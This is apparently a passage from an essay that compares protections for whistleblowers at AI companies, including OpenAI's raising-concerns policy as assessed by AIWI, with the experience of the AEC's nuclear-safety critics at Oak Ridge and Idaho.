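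The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called OpenAI's policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also objects that the policy offers no way to appeal, may not be legally enforceable and does not show that the compliance team is independent of management. Anthropic had published a narrower policy, on breaches of its own safety framework. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none.

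AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before reporting anything serious, and cites research finding that over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Most people may tell their employer first, so that figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous.

### Comparison with the AEC's critics

Researchers at Oak Ridge and in Idaho depended on the AEC for their funding and had few other places to do the same work. AI researchers can move more easily. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni at the evaluator Apollo Research and Wang at Britain's AI Security Institute. Their shares make them dependent in a different way, since a public warning could reduce the value of their own savings. Outside evaluators are in a position more like the Idaho laboratory's, because they rely on developers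 for access.

The AEC's critics also had a hearing where lawyers could question both sides under oath. Haire and Milton Shaw testified within days of each other about why the AEC had edited the Idaho reports, and anyone could compare their answers. OpenAI and the people it fired have exchanged public statements instead. A lawsuit could produce sworn evidence, but only if one of the three brought it and did not settle. City councillors can question a witness such as Coxon, but participants in the AEC's hearing could also question witnesses about the agency's own documents.

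AI employees who talk to reporters anonymously are a closer counterpart to the AEC employees who mailed papers to the intervenors in unmarked envelopes. However, the intervenors could put a leaked memorandum into the record and question its author, while readers of the November article have only a reporter's summary of what the sources said.

At Oak Ridge, Alvin Weinberg reportedly protected staff who had displeased Shaw by moving them to other work. In the AI cases, no manager is known to have protected a critic this way. Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon only after he had resigned, and Balesni says he had the support of senior colleagues but lost his job anyway.
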